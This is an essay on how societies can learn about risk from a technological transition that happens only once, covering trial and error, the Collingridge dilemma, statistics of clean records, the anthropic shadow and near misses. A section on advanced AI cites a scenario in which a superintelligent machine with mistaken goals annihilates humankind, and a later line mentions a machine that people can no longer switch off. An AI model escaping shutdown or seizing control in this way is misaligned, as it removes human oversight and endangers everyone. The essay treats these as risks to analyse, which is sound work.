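# Learning from experience when a technological transition cannot be repeated

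## What makes a technological transition unrepeatable?

A technological transition is a change in how a society lives that follows from a new technology, such as the spread of the motor car or the arrival of nuclear weapons. An unrepeatable transition is one that a society goes through only once, so nobody can estimate its outcome from earlier runs of the same change. Most technology became safe through repeated trial and error. People built something, saw it fail, worked out why and built the next one differently. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky defended this method against the demand that inventors prove a technology safe before anyone tries it. Some transitions may not allow trial and error, because if the one trial goes badly and the damage is permanent or leaves nobody to deal with it, the lesson comes too late to use.

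A transition may happen only once, it may be irreversible (the society could not undo it in the time it has, even with all the resources it could muster), and its failure may be unsurvivable. Writers on this problem often conflate these three properties, but each limits learning from experience in a different way. The differences are easier to see after considering how experience helps people manage ordinary risks.

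### What experience does in ordinary risk management

Civil aviation is a useful example because it is dangerous in principle but very safe in practice. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, groups it with nuclear power among the complex systems in which a severe failure is unlikely but highly destructive. Analysts cannot fully work out the risks of such a system in advance, and severe failures are so rare that most people who work with it never see one. Operating experience with standardised equipment provides some of the missing knowledge. That experience includes many minor failures, which the aviation industry tracks meticulously.

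That experience is useful in three ways. First, it shows how often failures happen. An airline that has run a type of engine for a million hours and counted the shutdowns can calculate a shutdown rate and use it to decide how often to inspect. Second, it exposes wrong models. Engineers may have assumed that two hydraulic lines could not fail together, and a single accident in which both fail is enough to refute that assumption. Third, it allows repair, because the rest of the fleet and the regulator are still there after the accident. The aircraft can be grounded, one of the lines moved, and flights resumed.

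Estimating how often an outcome occurs takes many trials, but a single trial can refute a model if someone survives to examine the result. Repairing a technological change also requires survivors, who must still be able to alter it without prohibitive effort or loss.

### Once, irreversible, unsurvivable

A transition that happens only once can be quite harmless. In 1793 revolutionary France replaced the Gregorian calendar with one that had ten-day weeks. No country had made this change before, so the reformers had no record of earlier attempts from which to calculate how well people would accept it. They lacked nothing else, since everyone could watch what happened, and Napoleon restored the old calendar at the start of 1806.

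Irreversible changes, on the other hand, may be common. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described how Australian researchers trying to make a contraceptive virus for mice accidentally produced a highly lethal mousepox virus. They soon published the work in the open literature, and nobody can recall a published result. But scientists publish every day, and the world survived this publication, so editors and biologists can still count cases and revise their views about which results are dangerous.

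Unsurvivable failure is harder to isolate, because it depends on who has to survive. A crash can be unsurvivable for the people on board a passenger flight, but investigators on the ground still learn from it. Flights are also repeatable, and they are reversible in the sense that a pilot can turn back and an airline can close the route. Bostrom sorts risks by scope (personal, local or global) and by intensity. Victims can recover from or cope with an endurable harm, while a terminal harm annihilates or irreversibly cripples them. An annihilating harm leaves nobody to investigate only if it is global.

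If no one survives a failed transition, no one can discover which models were wrong or correct them. Unsurvivable events also bias the historical record used to estimate how often they occur. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) describes this bias as an "anthropic shadow": an event that would have prevented present-day observers from existing cannot appear in their past, however probable it was. The absence of such events from the record is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it appears.

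The cases that worry people combine these properties. *Managing Existential Risk from Emerging Technologies* (Beckstead and Ord, 2014), a chapter for the British government's chief scientific adviser, includes a case study by Huw Price and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh on pumping sulphate aerosols into the high atmosphere to cool the planet. There is only one atmosphere to try this on. Stopping the aerosols suddenly might also bring catastrophic warming, so a society that regretted the choice might have no easy way to reverse it. It is much less certain whether a failure would be unsurvivable.

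The first atomic detonation, in 1945, seemed for a while to have all three properties, because of a concern that it might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that this was impossible, but Bostrom still counts the detonation as the first man-made existential risk, because people have to base their decisions on the probability they can assign with what they know at the time.

### The Collingridge dilemma

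People can learn lessons late even when a transition is reversible and survivable. David Collingridge made this the subject of *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) explains that he began from two conditions for avoiding a technology's harms. People must know that the harm exists or is coming, and they must be able to change the technology to avoid it. His dilemma of control is that these conditions rarely hold at the same time. Early on, people could change the technology easily but do not know enough about its effects to justify doing so, and "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". His example was the motor car. In 1908 it was easy to change the car's design and use, but nobody could have anticipated the air pollution or the trouble with lead in petrol. By the time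 these harms were clear, decades later, cars were in use everywhere.

Collingridge used the term "entrenchment" for the way a technology becomes harder to change. Other technologies come to depend on a successful one, so changing it means changing them too. People who profit from it also organise to keep it, as *Social Control of Technological Risks* points out. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Genus and Stirling's 2018 review of his work, lists further obstacles he identified, including long lead times, large units and heavy capital costs. His answer was to favour decisions that are easy to correct, so that mistakes can be found quickly and cheaply and fixed at little cost. In practice this means many small units rather than a few very large ones, low fixed costs, and several technical options at once.

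Croy objects that this advice needs some of the foresight that Collingridge said was unavailable. Making a technology easy to correct costs money, and someone has to decide how much to spend. But if nobody in 1908 could foresee air pollution, nobody could work out what it would cost to monitor or how bad an uncorrected mistake would be. Croy concludes that prediction is a matter of degree, and that a society should make sure at least some of the options it develops are correctable.

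A more hopeful reply is that new technologies often do harm through familiar mechanisms. A new kind of engine still burns fuel and emits gases that chemists understand, so regulators can act early if they have political support. Even where they acted late, as with exhaust fumes, they have tended to catch up. On these grounds, *Social Control of Technological Risks* argues that experience since 1980 has refuted the starkest form of the dilemma, though the underlying tension remains. But the article counts catching up as success only if the affected natural systems do not collapse suddenly or irreversibly. An irreversible transition fails that condition. Collingridge's regulator finds late control expensive and slow, but after an irreversible change no amount of money can undo the harm.

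### The case against trial and error

Bostrom defined an existential risk as one where a bad outcome would annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". With such risks, he wrote, "There is no opportunity to learn from errors", and he called the reactive approach, in which people see what happens, limit the damage and learn from it, unworkable. He called instead for foresight about new kinds of threat and a willingness to take decisive preventive action and accept its economic costs and moral drawbacks. He also cautioned against trusting instinct, because human attitudes to danger formed through repeated disasters, such as earthquakes, epidemics and industrial accidents, and people may find it hard to take seriously a kind of disaster that nobody has witnessed. Beckstead and Ord gave British policymakers the same warning about trial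 and error in 2014.

The claim that a society cannot learn from such a failure is hard to fault when the failure means extinction. It needs qualification when the failure permanently ruins a society's prospects but leaves survivors, because some of them could still learn from the mistake even though they lacked the means to repair it.

The claim also concerns only the final disaster. Experience with its ingredients can still provide a good deal of evidence about it, and Bostrom uses such evidence when he discusses particular dangers. He treats the mousepox accident as evidence about engineered viruses. He is also somewhat reassured that particle accelerators won't destroy the planet, because cosmic rays naturally produce collisions at far higher energy densities than the accelerators of the time did.

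### Estimating from a record and from a model

There are broadly two ways to turn such evidence into an estimate of risk. Induction, as Xing and Amari define it in a chapter on engineering failure analysis, is reasoning from specific cases to a general conclusion. For risk, this means counting past outcomes and carrying their frequency forward. Beckstead and Ord do so for natural catastrophes such as asteroid impacts. Humans have existed for about 200,000 years, or 2,000 centuries. If the chance of natural extinction had been 1 in 500 in each century, the chance of lasting this long would have been

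(1 − 1/500)^2000 ≈ 0.018,

or a little under 2%. Assuming that the danger has stayed constant, the true figure is therefore probably lower than 1 in 500. The anthropic shadow falls across this argument as well, though the authors also cite the lifespans of other species (about 2.2 million years for the median mammal), which lends it some separate support.

The record for man-made dangers is far too short. The nuclear age has lasted less than a century. It has included no global nuclear war, but President Kennedy later put the odds of war during the Cuban missile crisis at "somewhere between one out of three and even". Extrapolating 500 safe centuries from that record would be rash. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe* makes the general point that data on past events cannot quantify the most severe catastrophes, because they have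 never happened.

Deduction starts from a model of how the disaster would come about. An analyst postulates the failure of a whole system and asks which failures of its parts would produce it. If the disaster lies at the end of a chain of events, the analyst can multiply probabilities along the chain. Beard and colleagues give the example of a pandemic that starts with influenza research, where someone in the laboratory must first catch the virus and biosecurity must then fail:

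P(pandemic) = P(infection) × P(biosecurity failure, given infection).

Laboratory infections have happened before, so a factor in the calculation may have a record even though the pandemic itself has none. This kind of deduction therefore relies on induction for some of its factors and adds a claim about how the factors combine.

In the *Fault Tree Handbook*, a manual for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues (1981) warn that because a decision follows directly from the analyst's model, a gross error in the model leads to a gross error in the decision. The inputs can also be wrong. Beard and colleagues report that two sets of authors applied the same simple model to the influenza research and reached probabilities more than seven orders of magnitude apart. Carl Sagan remarked that predictions of apocalypse do not allow experimental verification, "at least not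 more than once", whereas in aviation further flights would eventually show who was wrong.

Engineers also call a method "inductive" when it works forward from a fault to its effects, and Xing and Amari class event trees as inductive in this sense. An event tree follows a first fault through the success or failure of each safeguard. It can do this for an accident that has never occurred, so it is a model rather than a record of past accidents, though the word "inductive" may suggest otherwise.

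### Is advanced AI such a transition?

People disagree about whether a given transition is unrepeatable, and part of the disagreement is about how to describe it. Any event is unique if described in enough detail. Croy asks when a technology counts as genuinely new, and compares the car of 1908 with the electric car of 1990, whose consequences forecasters could anticipate much better because they had most of a century of experience with cars. Similarly, a new AI system is both the first of its kind and the latest in a long series of software releases, and it is not obvious which description an estimate should be based on.

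Some recent work on governing artificial intelligence treats it as an acute case of Collingridge's dilemma. According to *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), the risks of AI systems are difficult to forecast until companies deploy them at scale, and by then regulation has become hard. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) makes a similar argument, but stresses that the dilemma arises from human decisions and institutions, and that governance which adapts to new evidence can address it. This approach depends on harm coming in stages, with time for a society to respond between them. Bostrom described another possibility, in which the builders of the first superintelligent machine give it mistaken goals and its intellectual advantage lets it annihilate humankind, leaving no chance to respond afterwards.

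AI researchers were divided about the risks of AI well before today's systems existed. Beckstead and Ord compare a 2009 panel of about 20 leading researchers, who were sceptical about any large-scale loss of control, with a 2012 survey in which the median respondent gave an 8% chance to an "extremely bad" (existential) outcome. Only 29 of the 100 researchers surveyed replied, and Beckstead and Ord warn against taking the numbers at face value. Both the panel and the survey are now outdated as evidence about the technology.

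Much of the disagreement is about whether there will be a critical try, meaning an attempt whose failure could not be corrected, and whether what developers learn from weaker systems would still hold when they make that attempt. Someone who expects a long run of correctable failures has little reason to treat AI differently from aviation, but anyone who expects the decisive system to behave unlike its predecessors will think the lessons drawn from earlier failures are wrong or incomplete.

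## How does trial and error reduce risk, and where does it stop working?

Wildavsky defended trial and error in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He called the opposing demand for proof of safety "trial without error" and thought it would make people less safe. Much of his argument holds up well for ordinary technologies, but less well when a single error could be catastrophic. In those cases, people often cite the absence of any catastrophe so far as evidence of safety. That evidence is weaker than it seems, although one well-known reason for distrusting it is probably mistaken.

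### Small dangers in place of large ones

Wildavsky started from two premises, which the sociologist James Short (1990) finds hard to dispute in *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, his review of the book. Nobody can be certain what a new thing will do, and the same acts and objects produce both harm and safety. A new drug, for example, may poison some patients and cure others. A regulator who keeps it off the market prevents both the poisonings and the cures, and cannot know beforehand which would have been more numerous. Wildavsky therefore wanted to judge technologies by their net benefit rather than by whether they do any harm.

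People discover the net benefit by trying things on a small scale. According to Reason's *When Safety Becomes Dangerous*, the book describes many people trying unfamiliar things in small ways, and some are harmed, but society sees each hazard before it commits itself to a response. *Trial Without Error* (Wildavsky, 1979), a letter to *American Scientist* dated a few days after the reactor accident at Three Mile Island, describes how this works over time. First models are rarely reliable, and the pioneers suffer for it. Later builders remove the faults, but they can learn from the first models only if someone built them.

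Blocking trials also leaves old dangers in place. If trying something new costs more, people stick more often to existing practices, which also injure people. Wildavsky was sure that the steam engine would never have passed a test of trial without error. He thought nuclear power should be judged by comparing its dangers with those of the other energy sources that people could get within a decade at a price they would pay.

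He preferred resilience (the capacity to absorb and recover from dangers nobody predicted) to anticipation (preventing predicted dangers before they occur) because people can imagine far more harms than actually happen. A society that guards against all of them uses up resources it would need for recovery. It also tends to give the job of prevention to a few large organisations, which are likely to respond to a surprise slowly, uniformly and wrongly. For energy, he favoured a mix of sources instead. A change in the climate might disable solar power, and nuclear power might prove more dangerous than expected, but a country with both could cope with either surprise. In the book he generalised this into a "rule of sacrifice", which holds that a whole system stays stable only if its parts take risks and some of them fail.

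Wildavsky believed that history supported his view. Society had become safer even though people kept introducing new hazards, so he inferred that the safety benefits of new things must outweigh their dangers. Short thinks this goes too far. Scientists discovered many of these "new" hazards through research and better monitoring, and some of that monitoring might never have happened if governments had not tried to anticipate disease, so the long improvement in health is evidence for a mixture of anticipation and trial and error. Short also objects that Wildavsky added up benefits and harms across a whole society and paid little attention to who bears the harms, even though someone who dies early because of another person's experiment may get none of the benefit.

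### The errors it needs

Trial and error works when the errors are small, visible, traceable to their causes and correctable. *Averting Catastrophe* (Morone and Woodhouse, 1988) examines how American regulators dealt with five kinds of technological risk. It regards trial and error as a necessary part of any decision about a complex problem, but finds that environmental hazards often fail to meet the method's conditions.

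For this purpose, an error is small if it damages one part of a system and leaves the rest able to respond. Wildavsky advised sampling the unknown in small doses, but some trials cannot be done that way. Releasing gases that attack the ozone layer, for example, exposes the whole planet at once. Wildavsky also relied on backups, which he said work only if they fail independently of the parts they back up. Short calls this caveat critical because large, tightly coupled systems are prone to accidents in which one failure leads to others.

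People can't learn from even a small error until someone notices it. Persuasive evidence that the pesticide DDT was harmful took about 25 years to accumulate, and the evidence against lead and asbestos took longer. People kept using all three in the meantime, so the damage grew before anyone could learn from it.

Investigators must then trace the harm to its cause. Morone and Woodhouse counted more than 60,000 chemicals in commercial use in the United States. Most careful estimates at the time attributed between 4% and 10% of cancer deaths to chemicals at work and in consumer products and to air and water pollution. If one of those chemicals slightly raised the rate of a common cancer, doctors would struggle to identify which one. Asbestos was easier to identify because it causes mesothelioma, an otherwise rare cancer, and the number of cases rose dramatically.

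Finally, people must be able to correct the error, and must want to. A polluted aquifer can take centuries to recover. Wildavsky assumed that companies' short-term interests are compatible with the kind of learning he described. Short replies that empirical studies have not often supported this assumption, and that governments too have cut corners and concealed information.

Wildavsky did accept anticipation where people can predict a danger well and also know what to do about it. A city on a river that floods every spring, for example, should build a levee. Where people have only the prediction or only the remedy, he still leaned towards resilience, because badly informed prevention may do more harm than good. The exception for anticipation depends on how much people know, not on how severe the danger is. If nobody understands a danger well and nobody would survive it, this approach still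 favours resilience, even though no one would be left to recover. In the 1979 letter, Wildavsky did take severity into account, since he would guard in advance against the most likely or most dangerous evils and leave the rest to resilience.

### The objection from catastrophic error

Wildavsky objected that nothing could go ahead if even the smallest probability of irreversible disaster outweighed every other consideration, as some opponents of risky technologies argue. People can imagine a disaster following from almost any new activity, so an inventor who has to prove that none will happen must rule out one hypothetical after another. Doing nothing also carries risks, so someone could use the same argument against caution.

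Wildavsky also thought that appeals to caution count the severity of bad outcomes twice, because a risk assessment already weights the probability of each outcome by how awful it would be. In his view, assessors who finish this calculation and then say "Let's be conservative" are only protecting whatever policy they favoured at the start.

These replies work well against someone who objects to a bare possibility, but they are less convincing when a specific mechanism could make a trial end in disaster. The complaint about double counting assumes that the assessor has a probability to put into the calculation, and trial and error cannot supply one for a disaster that would end the trials. Wildavsky recognized that anticipating a risk depends on experience or theory: "If experience is unsafe, only theory is left." He meant this as a warning, because people can use theory to imagine endless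 dangers. But people who face a possible catastrophic error do have only theory to rely on, and the best they can do is improve it.

The rule of sacrifice does not help them either, because it works only when parts can fail separately, and a trial on the whole atmosphere has no such parts. Wildavsky accepted something close to this in his letter, where he said he would want to limit nuclear power if it were about to dominate the energy industry, since a country that depends on one source has no alternative if that source fails.

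Morone and Woodhouse found that American regulators tried to prevent the worst outcomes, and to limit the damage from any they failed to prevent, instead of waiting to learn from catastrophes. When regulators were uncertain, they sometimes assumed the worst, and they ran tests rather than relying on errors to emerge in use. By 1988, none of the catastrophes that critics had predicted had happened in the United States. Even the accident at Three Mile Island gave people living within fifty miles an average dose of less than 1% of their annual background radiation. Morone and Woodhouse wondered whether the country had been lucky, whether the damage had yet to appear, or whether the regulators' precautions had worked. Statistics can at least show how far luck could explain a record without catastrophes.

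### What a clean record proves

Suppose that a technology has some fixed probability p of failing disastrously each time people use it, and that the trials are independent, so that the outcome of one has no bearing on the next. The probability that n trials all go well is then

(1 − p)^n.

A clean record does not reveal p, but it makes large values of p hard to believe. Statisticians often draw the line at the value of p that would produce such a good record only 5% of the time. To find it, they solve

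(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, and so

p ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians use the rule of three, which says that if n trials produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. After 100 trials without a failure, the bound is about 3%. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6, so it takes about 46,000.

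The bound is not an estimate of the failure rate. A hundred clean trials are compatible with a rate of 3%, but also with one of 0.001%. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace had a way of getting a single figure. He began by treating every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After n clean trials, each value has a weight proportional to (1 − p)^n, and the average of p under those weights is

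∫ p(1 − p)^n dp ÷ ∫ (1 − p)^n dp = 1/(n + 2),

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. This is the probability that the next trial will fail. After 100 clean trials it is 1/102, or just under 1%. For large n it is about a third of the upper bound, because it is an average and the bound is a cautious limit. The table uses the exact bound, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), since the shortcut is inaccurate for small n.

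| Trials without failure | 95% upper bound | Laplace's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50% |
| 1 | 95% | 33% |
| 10 | 26% | 8.3% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 0.98% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.10% |
| 30,000 | 0.010% | 0.0033% |

With no trials, the upper bound excludes nothing. Laplace's 50% is no more informative, because it is only the average of his starting assumption. Someone who assumed at the start that disasters are rare would get a much lower figure from the same lack of evidence. When people must decide whether to go ahead with an unrepeatable transition, it is in the top row of the table, with no trials. If it goes well, it moves down one row, but by then they no longer need the estimate.

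Longer records without a disaster can also be weaker evidence of safety than people suppose. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. If each of those 81 years counts as one trial, the 95% upper confidence limit on the annual risk is about 3.7%, by the rule of three. At that rate, the probability of nuclear war within the next century would be about 98%. The record is also compatible with a tiny risk, so 3.7% is not an estimate of the actual risk. But eight decades without nuclear war do not prove that deterrence is safe.

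### When the trials are not alike

Both formulas assume that p is the same in every trial. The 81 years since 1945 include many quiet years and the year of the Cuban missile crisis. An average over such different years may be a poor guide to any particular future year.

Technologies change, partly because people learn from the trials. Suppose engineers have run ten successive versions of a machine a hundred times each, with no disaster. If all ten versions have the same failure rate, n is 1,000 and the upper bound on that rate is 0.3%. If the tenth version differs from the others in a way that matters, only its own hundred runs count, and the bound is 3%. The engineers may be about to switch on an eleventh version, for which n could be zero. They cannot determine which figure to use by counting trials. To pool the runs, they have to argue from the design that the versions are alike in the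 ways that matter, and that argument relies on a model of how the machine could fail.

When the changes only remove faults, the old trials overstate the danger, so the bound is higher than it needs to be. But people also take a good record as permission to attempt something more ambitious. By 1988 scientists had carried out thousands of experiments with recombinant DNA, which splice genetic material from one organism into another, without any known harm to health. Morone and Woodhouse thought this so reassuring that the burden of proof had shifted to the critics. If the count was 3,000, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1 in 1,000 on the chance of harm from each experiment. But the field was then moving out of the laboratory. Some observers worried about industrial-sized vats, and others about the release of new organisms, such as microbes that eat oil spills. Laboratory experiments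 provide little evidence about how an organism will spread outdoors, so the number of relevant trials for that danger was much closer to zero than to 3,000.

Trials may also not be independent. A hundred test flights on one calm afternoon all test the same weather, so they show almost nothing about whether the aircraft can survive a storm. Delayed harm causes a similar problem. If a chemical takes 25 years to make people ill, ten years of use without illness do not yet count as ten clean trials. Experience can also provide some useful information that the formulas leave out, because they count only complete failures and ignore near misses.

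### The anthropic shadow

A clean record might seem even weaker evidence of safety if a failure would have killed everyone who could have recorded it. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that, because of this effect, estimates taken from the historical record systematically understate the risk of such events. Beard and colleagues accept their argument for the effect.

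They illustrate the effect with a supervolcanic eruption on the scale of Toba, in Sumatra, which some researchers think reduced the human population to about 1,000 people 74,000 years ago. Let P be the probability that such an eruption occurs in a given period, and Q the probability that humans survive it. If humans exist at the end of the period, Bayes's theorem gives the probability that an eruption occurred as

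PQ / (1 − P + PQ).

With P = 0.5 and Q = 0.1, this is 0.05/0.55, or 1/11. The real probability of an eruption was 1/2, so according to Ćirković and colleagues, survivors who relied on their own past would underestimate the danger by a factor of 5.5. The factor grows without limit as Q approaches zero. They infer that people should place no confidence in historical estimates for events that would certainly extinguish humanity.

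They apply this to estimates of the danger from asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes, nearby exploding stars and very strong solar flares, to the extent that those estimates rely on traces found on Earth. Evidence from elsewhere, such as counts of exploding stars in other galaxies, reduces the bias.

The argument also affects the reassurance about particle colliders that Bostrom drew from cosmic rays in 2002. The physicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees had argued in 1983 that colliders are safe because the Earth and Moon have survived cosmic-ray collisions for about 4.5 billion years. By 2010 Bostrom and his co-authors had rejected this version of the cosmic-ray argument, because nobody would be here to notice if a natural collision had destroyed the Earth.

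### Survival as evidence

The philosopher Teruji Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that no such bias exists. On standard accounts of evidence, what people ought to believe depends on the evidence they have, and it does not matter in itself that they could not have had different evidence. The absence of past fatal eruptions is therefore evidence that such eruptions are rare, even though nobody could have observed the alternative.

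Thomas traces the factor of 5.5 to a confusion between two questions. One is how often survivors should expect to find eruptions in their record, given the chance of an eruption. If that chance is 1/2 in each period, the answer is only about 1/11 of past periods. The other, which survivors face, is how to infer the chance from the number of eruptions in the record. For this they must also count their survival as evidence, because long survival would be very improbable if deadly eruptions were common.

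A small calculation shows how the two effects combine. Suppose that life has lasted eleven generations, that the record contains one eruption, and that each eruption leaves a 10% chance of survival. The rate of eruptions could be high, at 1/2 per generation, or low, at 1/11. The probability of surviving all eleven generations is 0.55^11, or about 0.0014, at the high rate and about 0.39 at the low rate, so survival favours the low rate by a factor of about 281. Among survivors, however, the probability of a record with exactly one eruption is about 0.39 at the high rate and 0.099 at the low rate, which favours the high rate by a factor of 3.9. Ćirković and colleagues were concerned with this second effect. Together, the two effects favour the low rate by 281/3.9, or about 72 to 1. The deadliness of the eruptions cancels out, because one head in eleven coin tosses would favour a 1/11 chance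 of heads over a 1/2 chance by the same ratio.

To test whether being a survivor should change what someone infers from the record, Thomas imagines Jack on Earth and Jill on Mars, where eruptions on Earth cannot hurt anyone. Jill could have discovered that life on Earth had ended, so her own survival does not bias her evidence. She studies Earth's history and concludes that the rate of eruptions is close to the frequency in the record. Jack knows everything she knows about that history. The only relevant difference is that he knows he is Jack and she knows she is Jill, which is not evidence about volcanoes. So Jack should reach the same conclusion as Jill.

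Survivorship bias is still a problem in other settings. In another of Thomas's examples, a researcher seeks out ten centenarians who eat a Mediterranean diet and notes that none of them has had a fatal heart attack. This is weak evidence for the diet, because he would probably have found ten such people even if it were unhealthy. If he had picked ten young people at random and all of them had lived to 100, their survival would be good evidence for the diet.

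Defenders of the shadow can reply that humanity is more like the centenarians. If the universe contains enormous numbers of inhabited planets, some will have survived for a long time even if the danger is high, and their inhabitants will all look back on a safe past. But this reply works only if people reason as though they had been drawn at random from the survivors alone, which assumes survival and so prevents it from counting as evidence. If they reason as though they had been drawn from all observers, including those on planets that were soon destroyed, a long history is again evidence that the danger is low, because observers with long histories make up a smaller share of the total when the danger is high.

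Philosophers and statisticians still disagree about how to reason from one's own existence. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, compare one rule that tends to favour theories with many observers and another that often has the opposite effect. They propose that people use all their evidence, including the fact that they exist, and also treat themselves as a random draw from a wider class of observers. They argue that the choice of class does not affect the important conclusions as long as the class is large enough for the question. A class of only survivors seems too small for estimating how often planets fail to survive.

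Thomas's argument depends on one contested assumption, that people should match their beliefs to known chances in the ordinary way even when the outcome affects how many people will ever exist. Some theories deny this and imply that learning who one is can be evidence for a world with fewer people, and so for an early disaster. Thomas replies that a person estimating the bias of a coin should not have to consider how the coin will affect the population. That seems right, and it would be strange to treat the chance of a volcanic eruption differently.

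If Thomas is right, Beckstead and Ord's calculation from 2,000 centuries of human survival needs no discount for the anthropic shadow. In 2019, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall worried that such a record could mislead if humans needed a long, safe period to evolve into observers. Thomas shows that their model needs no correction for this once we also count the fact that observers evolved as evidence.

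The same applies to vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of the physical vacuum that would destroy every planet nearby. Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark used the date of the Earth's formation to avoid the shadow, and found with 95% confidence that such events are typically at least 2.5 billion years apart. Thomas instead uses the 13.7 billion years that have passed without one and gets at least 4.5 billion years, the same result as the rule of three. A new technology has no such record before its first use, so there is nothing for the shadow to distort, and the rule of three can't rule out any failure rate.

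## Can experience gained at lower stakes carry over to the decisive attempt?

A technology has no track record before its first use, but people who face an unrepeatable transition usually have some other experience to draw on, such as smaller versions they have run or disasters they have narrowly avoided. Organisations that rarely suffer disasters are in much the same position, and researchers have studied what they learn. People who worry about advanced AI disagree about how much such experience is worth.

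### Getting more out of one event

Organisations sometimes have to learn from an event that happened only once or nearly happened. *Learning from samples of one or fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991) describes two ways of doing this. An organisation can examine more of the event's details and consider several interpretations of them, or it can simulate experience it never had.

March and colleagues assess both methods for reliability and validity. Roughly, an interpretation is reliable if people in the organisation agree on it and keep agreeing, and valid if it helps them understand and predict what happens. An interpretation can have either quality without the other. For example, a company's managers may all blame a failed product on bad advertising when customers disliked the product itself. March and colleagues warn that their methods guarantee neither valid knowledge nor the organisation's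 survival.

Commercial aviation has become so safe that it needs rich descriptions of individual events. The Flight Safety Foundation (2022) points out that an industry that learns mainly from accidents learns less as accidents become rarer. The Foundation adopts March's advice to treat a unique event as a detailed story rather than a single data point. For example, investigators of one crash may find a worn part and a confusing instrument in the wreckage, and then look for both on aircraft that have not crashed.

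Stories can mislead because the people who tell them choose what to include. *Dealing with Unusual Experiences* (Garud, Dunbar and Bartel, 2010) recommends storytelling for events that fit no familiar category, but also describes how much stories leave out. In one example, a researcher walking along a beach in Kerala mostly noticed which jobs the men did and which the women did, because she was interested in gender and work. An engineer and an accountant who investigate the same accident may each find its cause in the part they understand. A written report then leaves out more detail, and its readers interpret what remains through their own experience.

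An explanation of a single event is hard to check. An investigator who suspects that a confusing instrument caused a plane crash could look at a hundred crashes and see whether the instrument was present in most of them. If there has been only one crash, the investigator has to rely on what is already known about how pilots and instruments work, so the quality of the lesson depends on knowledge gained elsewhere.

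### Near misses

A near miss is an event that went part of the way to a disaster before something stopped it. Near misses are much more common than disasters, so they offer more to learn from. A news story from Georgetown University describes a study of one month's surveillance data from four airports. No two aircraft collided on the taxiways, but at John F. Kennedy airport in New York, aircraft came within three seconds of a possible collision eight times in 148,883 interactions, or about once every 18,600.

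People can take a near-collision between two aircraft as proof that the system works or as evidence that it is vulnerable. Which is right depends on what prevented the collision. If a controller saw the danger and warned the pilot, a safeguard worked, and the event is some evidence that the system works. If the pilot happened to brake for an unrelated reason, the event shows only that two aircraft can get that close.

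Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, argue that when chance has helped to avert a failure, managers judge the event a success and so feel safer, even though the calculated risk may be no lower. In later research with Matthew Cronin, they found that people who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated the next danger and made riskier decisions (abstract quoted in Schneier, 2015, *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*). The situations they studied included a household in the path of a hurricane and a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season.

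The loss of the space shuttle *Columbia* in 2003 followed this pattern. Foam had fallen on most earlier flights without causing significant damage. According to Garud and colleagues, NASA had once treated falling foam as a safety risk in flight but later reclassified it as acceptable. On *Columbia*'s last flight, a blurry image showed a piece that looked larger than usual to some engineers. They wanted to run tests immediately, but others pointed to the earlier flights and saw no need. The engineers who thought this case was different had to prove it, and they could not do so before the shuttle broke up on its return to Earth.

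Near misses are more useful to people who can say what else a disaster would have needed. In the Gulf of Mexico, dozens of deep-sea wells had minor blowouts over two decades while crews were cementing them, and each time luck, such as a favourable wind or the absence of anyone welding nearby, helped to prevent an explosion. Suppose that a company drills 100 wells, that gas escapes from three of them, and that none explodes. Counting explosions gives only an upper bound of about 3% per well. But an explosion needs both escaping gas and something to ignite it, and the company can find out from ordinary working days how often a source of ignition is present. If the answer is a fifth of the time, and escapes are no more likely on those days, the chance of an explosion at each well is about

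0.03 × 0.2 = 0.006,

or 0.6%. The company has an estimate without ever having had an explosion, although three escapes are too few to make it precise.

This works because the company can observe the missing ingredient separately. Before an unrepeatable transition, the missing ingredient may be something nobody has observed, such as how a machine behaves once people can no longer switch it off. In that case, near misses can show how often events reach the last barrier, but not whether it will hold.

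### Histories that did not happen

An organisation can also ask how an event might have gone differently. Woo (2021), in *Counterfactual Disaster Risk Analysis*, recommends this to actuaries, who normally treat the record of past losses as fixed. He regards history as only one of the ways things might have turned out, because so much depends on chance. An analyst can take a real event, vary it slightly, and see which small changes would have led to a disaster. For example, an insurer can learn a good deal from a storm that missed a city by fifty kilometres if its track could easily have shifted, even though the storm adds nothing to the city's record of losses.

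When an analyst considers how a storm might have gone differently, physics limits the changes they can reasonably make. The limits are looser for political and technological histories, so a pessimistic analyst can usually find a small change that would have ended in disaster, and an optimistic one can dismiss every such change as far-fetched. Simulations also leave out anything their designers did not think of.

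Even with plenty of data, it is hard to estimate the chance of something that has never appeared in it. Statisticians call the total probability of all unseen outcomes the "missing mass". If a naturalist has caught 1,000 butterflies, for example, the missing mass is the chance that the next one will belong to a species she has not caught yet. A standard estimate, called Good–Turing, is the number of species she has caught exactly once divided by the number of butterflies she has caught. If there are 20 such species, the estimate is 2%.

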